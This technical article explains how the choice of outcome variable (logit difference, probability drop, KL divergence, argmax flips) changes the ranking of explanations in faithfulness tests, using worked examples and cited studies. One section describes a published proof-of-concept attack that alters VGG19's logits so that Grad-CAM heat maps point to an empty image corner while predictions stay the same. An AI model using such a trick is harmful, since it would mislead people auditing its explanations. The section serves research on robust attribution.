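# Choosing the outcome variable when testing whether an explanation is faithful

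## What does a faithfulness test measure?

A faithfulness test is an experiment that compares an explanation of a machine-learning model's output with what the model actually does. The explanation may be a heat-map over the words of a sentence, a list of components inside the model, or a paragraph in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. The tester changes something that should matter if the explanation is right, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The quantity used to measure this change is the outcome variable. Several outcome variables are in common use, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

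Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define an explanation as the information that a model provides to its user. An explanation can meet this definition without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but misdescribes the model. They also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

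People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Tests therefore examine the model's behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. One of its cases is consumer credit in the United States, where a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and those must be the model's reasons if a model made the decision.

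Faithfulness tests are most often applied to attributions, which give each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to one output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map of these scores as a set of claims about which parts of the input the model relied on, and such claims can be stress-tested.

### The four steps

1. The tester takes from the explanation the parts that it marks as important, for instance the three words with the highest attribution scores.
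2. The tester intervenes on those parts. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or overwriting an input feature or an internal component.
3. The tester runs the model on the altered input and compares the new output with the old one. This comparison gives a value for the outcome variable.
4. The tester repeats the procedure on many inputs and averages the results.

If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts of the input it marks as important should change the output substantially. This test is called comprehensiveness. The companion test, sufficiency, keeps only the important parts, which should leave the output unchanged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a simple version of the removal test. It gives a score of 1 if the model's prediction changes after the *k* most important portions of the input are removed, and 0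 otherwise. It then averages this score over different values of *k* and then over inputs.

### One deletion, several answers

A prediction starts out as a list of logits. A logit is the unnormalised score that the model gives to one class or, in a language model, to one token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

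The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. The class with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit, is the argmax, or top answer.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and a tester gives it the review "A savage, brilliant film". An attribution method ranks "savage" as the most important word, so the tester deletes it.

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
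|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.574 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.090 | 0.348 |
| Negative | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.245 | 0.078 |

The raw logit for "positive" falls by 1.0. A logit difference compares "positive" with a second class, and here the choice of that class determines the sign of the change. The lead of "positive" over "neutral" shrinks by 1.5, from 2.0 to 0.5, but its lead over "negative" grows from 1.0 to 2.0.

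The probability drop is 0.665 − 0.574 = 0.091. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, or ½ × (0.091 + 0.258 + 0.167) = 0.258. That is nearly three times the probability drop, because the probability of "negative" also fell and the probability of "neutral" rose by the sum of both drops.

KL divergence weights the log-ratio of old to new probability by the old probability and sums the terms: Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where *p* is the distribution before the deletion and *q* is the distribution after it. For this review the terms are 0.098, −0.122 and 0.281, which sum to 0.257. (This is close to the total variation distance only by coincidence.) Swapping *p* and *q* gives 0.297, so a tester who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction.

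The top answer is "positive" both before and after "savage" is deleted, so a test that counts only argmax flips records a zero for the word, although deleting it moved a quarter of the probability from one class to another.

A raw logit can also change when the probabilities don't. If all three logits in the second run were 1.0 higher, the probabilities would be the same, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax, but the raw logit shift for "positive" would be zero. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit a somewhat unprincipled measure, though they add that it tends to work in practice. A logit difference avoids the problem because adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged.

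### What each outcome variable leaves out

In the table below, *c* is the model's original prediction and *b* is a rival class that the tester chooses. The symbols *z* and *p* refer to the original run, and *z′* and *q* refer to the run after the intervention. The class *c* stays the same in both runs, even if the model then predicts another class. Shanklin and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a score.

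| Outcome variable | Formula | What it ignores | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit shift | z_c − z′_c | All other classes, so it can move when the probabilities do not | Logits |
| Logit difference (change in) | (z_c − z_b) − (z′_c − z′_b) | Every answer except the two named; whether *c* fell or *b* rose | Logits or log-probabilities of two answers |
| Probability drop | p_c − q_c | Where the lost probability went | Probability of one answer |
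| Argmax flip | 1 if the top answer changes, otherwise 0 | Any movement that leaves the top answer in place | The top answer |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(pᵢ − qᵢ) | Which answers gained and which lost | Whole distribution |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | Whether the change helped or hurt the answer of interest | Whole distribution |
| Downstream behaviour | Grade of the full response before, minus grade after | Shifts in scores that never reach the text | Generated text, usually from many runs |

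Downstream behaviour differs from the other six outcome variables, which describe a single prediction and take almost no extra computation once the model has run. A language model's reply is a long series of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens already written, so a small shift at one token may have no lasting effect or may change the rest of the reply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists sequence output among the open problems for large language models, because the researcher has to decide whether to explain the logit of one token, the probability of the whole sequence or the correctness of the answer. Measuring behaviour also requires a rule for grading the text, which introduces its own errors.

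Sampling also increases the number of runs a test needs. Language models commonly draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the film classifier were a language model that replied with one sampled word, a tester who saw only the replies would need about 225 runs before the deletion and 225 after it for the drop of 0.091 to be two standard errors from zero. A tester who could read the probabilities would need only one run before the deletion and one after it.

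Access to the model often limits which outcome variable a tester can use. *Diff Mining* (2026) sorts methods by what they require: white-box methods need the model's internals, grey-box methods need its next-token distributions, and black-box methods need only generated text. Many commercial models allow only black-box access or little more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax probabilities), and then only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. If both answers are among those tokens, a tester can still compute the logit difference, because it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. An exact KL divergence or total variation distance requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which has many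 thousands of tokens. The returned values also vary between identical requests, so a small shift may be noise. Where an interface gives no probabilities, repeated sampling can approximate them, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that this is less efficient.

These limits affected *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which removes pieces of an AI agent's context and, on open models, scores the tokens of the action under test directly. Closed models did not expose those scores, so the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether the context supported the action and computed log P(yes) − log P(no) for the first token of the reply. The paper describes this measure as weaker than direct scoring and not equivalent to it. Other closed endpoints gave no usable log-probabilities.

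*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires more access to the model. To test whether a model's written reasoning matters to its answer, it hides the reasoning and computes the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without it. The paper calls such measures black-box proxies because they don't require weights, but in *Diff Mining*'s terms they are grey-box.

A zero on a behavioural outcome does not mean that nothing happened inside the model, because text can fail to reveal even large internal changes. Chauvin and colleagues wanted to detect whether a provider had quietly altered a model. When they deleted weights from open models, their test on the log-probabilities of a single token was reliable with about a thousandth of the weights gone. A rival test, which compared sampled replies of 50 tokens, became reliable only when about half the weights were gone. This was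 not a test of explanations, and a change too small to show in the text may not need explaining.

### The other choices in a test

Two tests with different outcome variables usually differ in other ways too, so if they rank explanations differently, there is more than one possible cause. Separating these causes goes back to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. Each method combines three independent choices: how it removes features, what model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The model behaviour may be the probability of one class, its log-odds, or the loss (a penalty for how wrong the prediction is), either on one input or across a dataset. The framework describes explanation methods, but it also applies to tests, where the model behaviour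 becomes the outcome variable.

The choice of what replaces the removed part matters a great deal. In an image, the tester can black out a pixel, turn it grey or blur it. Inside a network, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the tester can overwrite an activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value from a run on another input. The last option, called activation patching, lets the tester choose what to vary. For example, swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" while the model reads "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest of the task the same.

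Covert and colleagues measured how much the result of a faithfulness test depends on what replaces the removed features. They explained a digit classifier's loss, rather than its class probabilities, on 100 handwritten digits. They then removed the pixels in order of importance and recorded the average loss, where a higher loss meant a better explanation. Two of the explanation methods summarised influence with Shapley values, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory. One treated missing pixels as zeros, and the other used a surrogate, a second model trained to handle missing pixels. When the test also replaced pixels with zeros, the average loss was 10.29 for the zero-based method and 4.44 for the surrogate-based method. When the test used the surrogate, it was 0.47 for the zero-based method and 3.15 for the surrogate-based method. The ranking reversed even though the outcome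 variable stayed the same, so a reversal between two published benchmarks is weak evidence about outcome variables unless both removed features in the same way.

The amount of text removed can also distort a comparison. Explanations that point to whole phrases cover more text than those that point to single words, and deleting more text tends to change the output more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adjusts *k*, the number of parts removed, for each type of explanation so that the same number of tokens is removed in every case.

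A faithfulness test also needs a way to turn outcomes into a verdict. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish the model's score from the rule that assesses it and the rule that aggregates the assessments. Some tests reward a large drop. Another, called infidelity, predicts the drop by summing the altered features' attributions, then penalises the squared difference between the predicted and observed drops. If an attribution method gave "savage" a score of 0.30, the observed probability drop of 0.091 would count in its favour under the first rule and against it under the second. Averaging can also hide variation between reviews, since a mean drop of 0.09 over ten reviews may come from ten drops of 0.09, or from one of 0.9 and nine of zero.

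Papers do not always report enough to tell these choices apart. In the first item of their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state whether they explain a logit, a probability, a loss or some other output. Sarpong and Commey also recommend several checks before treating a disagreement between two attribution methods as real. The first is that both methods address the same output and features, and the next is to compare how each handles missing features and how large its approximation error is.

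## Why can two outcome variables rank the same explanations differently?

Shanklin and colleagues call two faithfulness tests rank-non-equivalent if, in at least one case, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their definition holds the outcome variable fixed and varies the rest of the test. Rankings can also reverse when two tests use the same inputs, explanations and ablations and differ only in the outcome variable. These reversals have arithmetical causes, most of which come from the shape of the softmax function.

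The simplest case is a model with two classes. If *c* is the predicted class and *b* is its only rival, the softmax reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = z_c − z_b

The probability *p* of *c* therefore depends only on the logit difference *d*, and rises with *d*. On a single input, the explanation whose ablation causes the larger fall in *d* also causes the larger fall in *p*. The two outcome variables can rank explanations differently only when testers average over several inputs, as they nearly always do.

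### Three inputs, three winners

Suppose a tester compares three explanations, X, Y and Z, each of which names a different component of a two-class model as important. The tester ablates each component on the same three inputs, where the model's logit differences are 8, 2 and 0.2 before ablation. Each ablation changes the model's output on only one input.

| Explanation | Logit difference | Probability | Logit drop | Probability drop | Top answer flips |
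|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 → 3 | 0.9997 → 0.953 | 5.0 | 0.047 | No |
| Y | 2 → 0.1 | 0.881 → 0.525 | 1.9 | 0.356 | No |
| Z | 0.2 → −0.2 | 0.550 → 0.450 | 0.4 | 0.100 | Yes |

Averaged over the three inputs, X has the largest logit drop, at 1.67, against 0.63 for Y and 0.13 for Z. Y has the largest mean probability drop, at 0.119, against 0.033 for Z and 0.016 for X. Z has the highest flip rate, one in three, because it is the only explanation that changes a top answer.

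KL divergence gives another order. Measured from the original distribution to the new one, its mean is 0.097 for Y, 0.016 for X and 0.007 for Z. Y still ranks first, as it does on probability drop, but X and Z swap places. For small changes, the KL divergence between two-class distributions is roughly the squared change in probability divided by 2p(1−p), where p is the original probability. Squaring shrinks a modest change like Z's, and the divisor enlarges a change like X's, which starts from a probability close to 0 or 1.

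### Saturation

X does badly on probability because it acts on an input where the model is already almost certain. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the slope of a softmax probability with respect to each logit. For a class's own logit, the slope is *p*(1−*p*), and with two classes this is also the slope with respect to the logit difference. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The slope of the log probability is 1−*p*, so it shrinks towards zero only as *p* approaches 1.

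| Logit difference | Probability | Slope of probability | Slope of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.248 | 0.450 |
| −3.5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.971 |

A small logit change at 0.2 moves the probability more than 700 times as far as the same change at 8. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. (The most that 2 logits can add is 46 points, from 27% to 73%.)

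Attribution scores have the same problem when a method divides up a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, whose scores must add up to the change in the output from a reference input. They consider a model whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with both features at zero in the reference, which gives an output probability of 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost exactly 1 and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both features are 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, and each feature receives 0.25. A feature that added 100 to the logit thus scores half as much as one that added 50. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing contributions to the logit instead.

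The logit drop isn't necessarily a better measure than the probability drop. Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit differences because a language model's components add their outputs together. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it can't easily add 0.20 to a probability, because that depends on the other components' outputs. This argument concerns the model's mechanism, whereas the practical importance of a change depends on how the model is used. Someone who acts on the model's answer once would barely notice the change from 99.97% to 95.3% that X causes, but someone who samples thousands of answers would notice, since the rival answer becomes about 140 times as common.

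How much saturation matters depends on how confident the model is on the test inputs. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of how language models represent moral reasoning, uses a logit difference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers for this reason. The probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of its examples, and the paper describes shifts in probability there as negligible. This slightly overstates the problem for examples near 0.1, where the slope is still 0.09, more than a third of its maximum. The argument is strongest for examples with probabilities far below 0.1.

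### The floor at zero

A probability can't go below zero, so it can't drop by more than its starting value. This matters most when a tester is looking for harmful components, which push the model away from the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.03 before the intervention. A helpful component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 0.186, an increase of 0.156. A harmful component that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.004, a drop of 0.026. The two effects are equal in logits, but the helpful one is six times as large in probability. No harmful component can lower the probability by more than 0.03, so a tester who counts only effects larger than that will miss every harmful component.

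Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that probability failed to pick out a component that earlier work had shown to be harmful. They conclude that probability must miss such components whenever it starts close to zero, because it can barely fall any further. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, make the same point about components that demote particular answers to multiple-choice questions. After the softmax, the effects of these components can be indistinguishable from those of components that do nothing.

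A tester can also put a floor on a score based on logit difference by clipping it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, computes confidence intervals for activation patching results, using scores that must lie between 0 and 1. Each patch's score is the share of the lost logit difference that it restores, clipped to that range. A component whose patch lowers the logit difference further therefore scores 0, the same as a component with no effect.

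Because the starting probability limits the drop, scores from different inputs and models are on different scales. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) examines this for the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in probability as the tester removes more and more of the features that an attribution method ranks highly. The highest and lowest scores that any ranking of features could reach varied across inputs and models. Rescaling each score by these limits substantially changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of the attribution methods within a single model. On any one input, the limits are the same for every method, so rescaling can't change their order. Their order within a model can change only when scores are averaged across inputs.

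### The decision threshold

The top answer flips when *d* falls below zero. This takes a drop of more than 0.2 on the input that starts at 0.2, but a drop of more than 8 on the input that starts at 8. Z ranks above X on flips, even though its logit drop is less than a tenth of X's, because its drop occurs on the input where *d* started near zero.

Thresholds also give misleading scores when several features contribute to the answer. If three words each contribute 1 to a lead of 2.5, deleting any one of them leaves the answer unchanged and all three score zero. If the tester deletes them one after another, the third deletion flips the answer, so whichever word is deleted last gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors, but they still regard accuracy as a good fit for confirming a finished hypothesis, when the researcher may care specifically whether the model gets the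 answer right.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report a case in which a threshold hides a large effect. They patched a single direction in one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small while it chose between two names to complete a sentence. The correct name led by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of about 33 to 1. The patch removed 46.7% of that lead on average but made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of runs. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit figure is more informative, because three such components together would reliably change the answer.

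They also show that the direction played almost no part in the model's normal computation, and that the patch worked by activating a usually dormant pathway. The large logit shift was therefore good evidence that the patch had an effect, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. Switching to another outcome variable would not have fixed this, because the problem was the intervention.

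The 11 patches they compared also came out in the same order on logit difference and on flips, except that three tied at zero on flips. One likely reason is that the prompts all had the same form, so the model's initial logit differences were broadly similar.

Makelov and colleagues divide each fall in the logit difference by its starting value, and this scaling can change a ranking. A fall of more than 100% is a flip, so the scaled measure gives more weight to inputs near the threshold. In the example above, the mean fractional falls are 21% for X, 32% for Y and 67% for Z, which reverses the order from the unscaled logit drop.

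Different starting points caused a reversal in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), which tested models' behaviour rather than explanations. It measured how facts such as being a caregiver move language models towards one of two people in a medical allocation decision. The caregiver fact in DeepSeek V4 Flash produced the largest mean probability shift of any combination of model and fact, but the flip rate was only 0.19, against 0.81 for GPT-5-mini. In some cases DeepSeek V4 Flash had started so far below a probability of 0.5 that even a large shift did not cross it. When the researchers pooled the models, both outcome variables ranked the facts in much the same order, with caregiving and wealth well ahead of the rest.

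### More than two classes

With three or more classes, outcome variables can disagree even on a single input. The probability of *c* now depends on its lead over every rival:

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_c − z_j))), summing over every class j other than c

A logit difference includes only one of these leads. The film review from earlier, "A savage, brilliant film", had logits of 3.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 2.0 for negative. Deleting "savage" changed them to 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0. Suppose deleting "brilliant" instead gives 3.0, 1.0 and 3.5.

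| Outcome variable | Deleting "savage" | Deleting "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the raw logit for positive | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fall in the lead over neutral | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fall in the lead over negative | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fall in the lead over the mean of both rivals | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability drop | 0.091 | 0.306 |
| Top answer flips | No | Yes |

"Savage" is the more important word when the outcome is the raw logit or the lead over neutral, and "brilliant" is more important for every other outcome. A tester who uses a logit difference therefore has to choose a rival answer and keep to it. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the dataset's answer with the highest-scoring alternative and fixes both before intervening. If the rival could change to whichever token currently scored highest, the score would have a kink at each change. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*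 (2026) avoids picking a single rival by taking the mean logit of the correct answers minus the mean logit of the other valid answers. Both sets come from the dataset, so they do not depend on what the model predicts after the intervention.

The raw logit also has the weakness mentioned earlier: adding a constant *t* to every logit changes it but leaves the probabilities alone, because a factor of exp(t) cancels:

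exp(z_c + t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + t) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The top answer and the KL divergence therefore stay the same. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how AI agents select tools, also proves the converse, that two sets of logits giving identical probabilities can differ only by a constant.

Lerma and Lucas show how using raw logits can change a ranking. If a feature raises every logit at the same rate *K*, it has no effect on the probabilities, but a method based on raw logits gives it a score of *K*. Two training runs could produce models with identical predictions but different values of *K*. One feature might then rank far above another in the first model and far below it in the second, although neither affects the probabilities in either model. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that uses this to distort a model's heat maps without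 altering its predictions.

Subtracting the mean over all classes removes the constant, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this correction for attributions to logits. But a constant cancels only if it is added to the logits that enter the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that some models first pass their logits through a function that caps large values. With a cap of 30, logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, a gap of 7.8. Adding 10 to both logits before the cap gives 22.8 and 17.5, a gap of 5.4, so the shift changes the prediction.

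Some components raise many logits but not all of them. Zhang and Nanda imagine one that raises the logit of every name in a task where the model has to pick the right name. They think a tester should not credit this component with the choice. The shared increase cancels in the logit difference between two names, but the probability of the right name may rise because it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider the comparison with the whole vocabulary useful because it separates a change specific to the answers from a general drift in the logits. They report both measures.

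KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that are not candidate answers. Suppose a language model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "No" 0.15, "The" 0.30 and "It" 0.10. Ablating one component swaps the probabilities of "The" and "It". The KL divergence is 0.220, although the probability of "Yes" and the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" have not changed. Ablating another component lowers "Yes" to 0.33 and raises "No" to 0.27. This cuts the lead of "Yes" from 1.10 logits to 0.20, but the KL divergence is only 0.051. KL divergence therefore ranks the first component higher, which is wrong if the tester wants to know what drives the choice between "Yes" and "No".

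KL divergence suits a tester who wants to know whether an explanation accounts for the model's entire output. It also counts every departure from the original distribution as a positive amount, so helpful and harmful components can't cancel each other out. Heimersheim and Nanda see this as its attraction, at the cost of tracking variation that the researcher may not care about. (It is also flat at its starting point, a difficulty for methods that search by following gradients.)

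### When the rankings must agree

On a single input with two classes, the logit drop and the probability drop give the same order, and flips can tie two explanations but never reverse their order. The same is true over many inputs if one explanation has the larger effect on every input, because averaging can't reverse that order. KL divergence and total variation distance also agree if both explanations lower the probability of *c*. These results all assume that a larger effect counts as better. Tests such as infidelity, which compare the observed drop with a predicted one, can still reverse the order.

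The condition on every input is stricter than necessary for the three main outcome variables. Every explanation starts from the same original outputs, so ranking explanations by mean drop is the same as ranking them by the mean of some function of *d*, the logit difference after ablation. For the logit drop, the function is *d* itself. For the probability drop it is the sigmoid curve p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and for flips it is a step at zero. None of these functions decreases as *d* rises. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical result about functions that never decrease, known as first-order stochastic dominance. One set of values has a mean at least as low as another's under every such function exactly when, for every threshold, the share of its values at or below the threshold is at least as large as the other set's.

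Suppose an explanation W takes the first input from 8 to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. The logit differences after ablation are 0.05, 0.2 and 2 for W, and 0.1, 0.2 and 8 for Y. Each of W's sorted values is no higher than the corresponding value for Y, so W must do at least as well on all three outcome variables, even though it has no effect on the input that Y changes. No pair among X, Y and Z meets this condition. For example, X leaves 0.2, 2 and 3, while Z leaves −0.2, 2 and 8, so Z has the lower minimum and X the lower maximum.

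With more classes, the corresponding condition is that the first explanation reduces the lead of *c* over every other class by at least as much as the second does, on every input. By the formula for p_c, the first explanation then also lowers the probability of *c* by at least as much. Any class that scores higher than *c* under the second explanation also does so under the first. KL divergence may still rank the explanations differently, because it also depends on how the probability is spread among the other classes.

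Real components and features will often fail these conditions, because they act strongly on some inputs and weakly on others. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studies how audio-language models classify speech as showing cognitive impairment. To deal with this problem, it accepts an intervention as evidence only if the effect differs from that of matched random interventions on both the change in mean probability and the mean change in log-odds. It reports flips for interpretation only. X might well fail this test, because its mean probability drop of 0.016 could be hard to tell from the effect of a random ablation.

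## Do attribution methods win when the test measures the output they were built to explain?

An attribution method divides up the credit for one particular output of the model, its target. A faithfulness test may measure a different output. A method that explains a logit might do well in a test that scores logit drops and badly in one that scores probability drops, possibly only because the first test measures the method's target.

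### What the methods explain

Grad-CAM produces heat maps for image classifiers built from convolutional layers. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM measures how steeply the target rises with the values in each grid, averages these slopes to get one weight per grid, and adds up the weighted grids. *Grad-CAM* (2016) lets the user choose any target, but its example is the logit for "dog".

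Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. For each feature it multiplies the distance covered by the average slope of the output *F* along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ da, with the slope taken at x′ + a(x − x′)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines *F* as a function with values between 0 and 1, a range that fits a probability but not a logit. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x.

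LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients become the scores. For a classifier, that output is usually the probability of one class. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value and can explain any numerical output. Anchors instead explains the model's decision. It looks for a short rule, such as "the review contains the word *brilliant*", that almost guarantees the same top answer however the rest of the input changes.

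Studies don't always apply a method to the output named in its original definition, so two papers that both report results for "integrated gradients" may have explained different outputs. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that PyTorch classifiers usually stop at the logits. Users of popular explanation toolkits therefore often apply integrated gradients to a logit, although its inventors designed it for a probability. Lerma and Lucas found the opposite mistake in some versions of Grad-CAM, which use the probability where the original used the logit. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), allows either output in its definition of a gradient method.

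### Before or after the softmax

Lerma and Lucas argue for the probability because training minimises a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct class. For an image of class *c*, the loss is −ln p_c, so its slope with respect to any feature is the slope of p_c divided by −p_c. The logit of the correct class is not enough to show how a feature affects the loss, because the loss also depends on every other logit.

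The two targets are closely related, as Wang and Wang show. Differentiating the softmax and collecting terms gives

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) × [∂z_c/∂x − Σ αⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x], summing over every class j other than c

where αⱼ is the probability that class *j* would have if *c* were not an option. The bracket is a contrast: it takes the feature's effect on the logit of *c* and subtracts a weighted average of its effects on the rivals, with the likeliest rivals counting most. Explaining a probability with gradients therefore amounts to explaining why the model chose *c* over the alternatives.

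In the film review example, the logits were 3.0 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 2.0 for negative, so the weights are 0.27 for neutral and 0.73 for negative. Suppose one feature changes the three logits at rates of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9, and another changes them at rates of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A method that explains the logit for "positive" scores the features 1.0 and 0.5. A method that explains the probability scores them 0.07 and 0.19, which reverses their order, because the first feature raises the logit for "negative" almost as much as the logit for "positive".

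Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose probability gradients shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain. This problem is probably smaller than it looks, because the factor p_c(1 − p_c) in the formula is the same for every feature of an input. It can't change their order on that input unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The factor does matter for methods that add up gradients from several points. When applied to a probability, integrated gradients gets most of its scores from the part of the path where the model is undecided. It doesn't have this bias when applied to a logit.

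The same reasoning applies to the log-probability, which Lerma and Lucas suggest as a third target. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p_c, so at a single point the two heat maps differ only in scale. In their example images, Grad-CAM produced almost the same map for both targets, but RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients along a path, produced visibly different maps.

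Log-probabilities made a larger difference in *DAM* (2024), which generates 3D shapes that maximise a class's output, to show what the model associates with that class. Maximising the probability succeeded 99.7% of the time, against 61.5% for the log-probability. But maximising the log-probability produced shapes that scored much higher for being representative and varied, at 1.78 against 1.13 (the minimum is 1). These shapes explain a whole class rather than attribute the output for one input, but here too the best target depended on what the researchers measured.

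### A network with misleading logits

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as an earlier section showed. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas used this to attack VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but each logit now depends heavily on the top left corner of the image, and so do the heat maps that Grad-CAM computes from the logits.

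In one photograph, Grad-CAM on the original network highlighted a football. On the altered network it highlighted the empty corner, and did so again for a different class. The heat maps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the fault, because the added connection has no effect on the loss.

This is a proof of concept on a few images, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces distortions this large. It is a good argument against explaining a single raw logit, but it doesn't favour probabilities over logit differences, because the added amount cancels in both.

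Lerma and Lucas also appeal to implementation invariance, the requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. They conclude that integrated gradients has to use probabilities. That follows only if the probabilities are the network's output. Someone who treats the logits as the output would say that the two versions of VGG19 compute different functions and should get different explanations.

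### The case for logits and for contrasts

As described earlier, Shrikumar and colleagues argued for explaining logits because explanations of a probability near its ceiling split credit in misleading ways. Wang and Wang conclude that explanations of logits better show where an object is, while explanations of probabilities better show what separates one class from another. They would choose between the two based on the explanation's purpose.

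Their opening example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The model gives that species a probability of 0.221 and the similar northern fulmar 0.731. Grad-CAM on either logit highlights the bird, because its body supports both answers. Blurring every pixel that counted against "albatross" on the logit map should have raised the probability of "albatross", but lowered it to 0.013. Doing the same with the contrastive map raised it to 0.835.

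A contrast can also name a single rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" for any two classes. Wang and Wang object that comparing a class with only its strongest rival leaves out every class below the top two. With two strong candidates, the comparison also produces mirror-image maps for them. The objection is fair if the user wants to know why *c* won overall, but a user who asked about one specific rival doesn't need the other classes.

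### When the match decides the winner

Wang and Wang tested on nine networks whether the target matters by nudging the pixels of 50,000 images in the direction given by each explanation. Nudges based on the logit's gradient raised the logit, while those based on the weighted contrast, or on the contrast with the strongest rival class, raised the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and found the same pattern.

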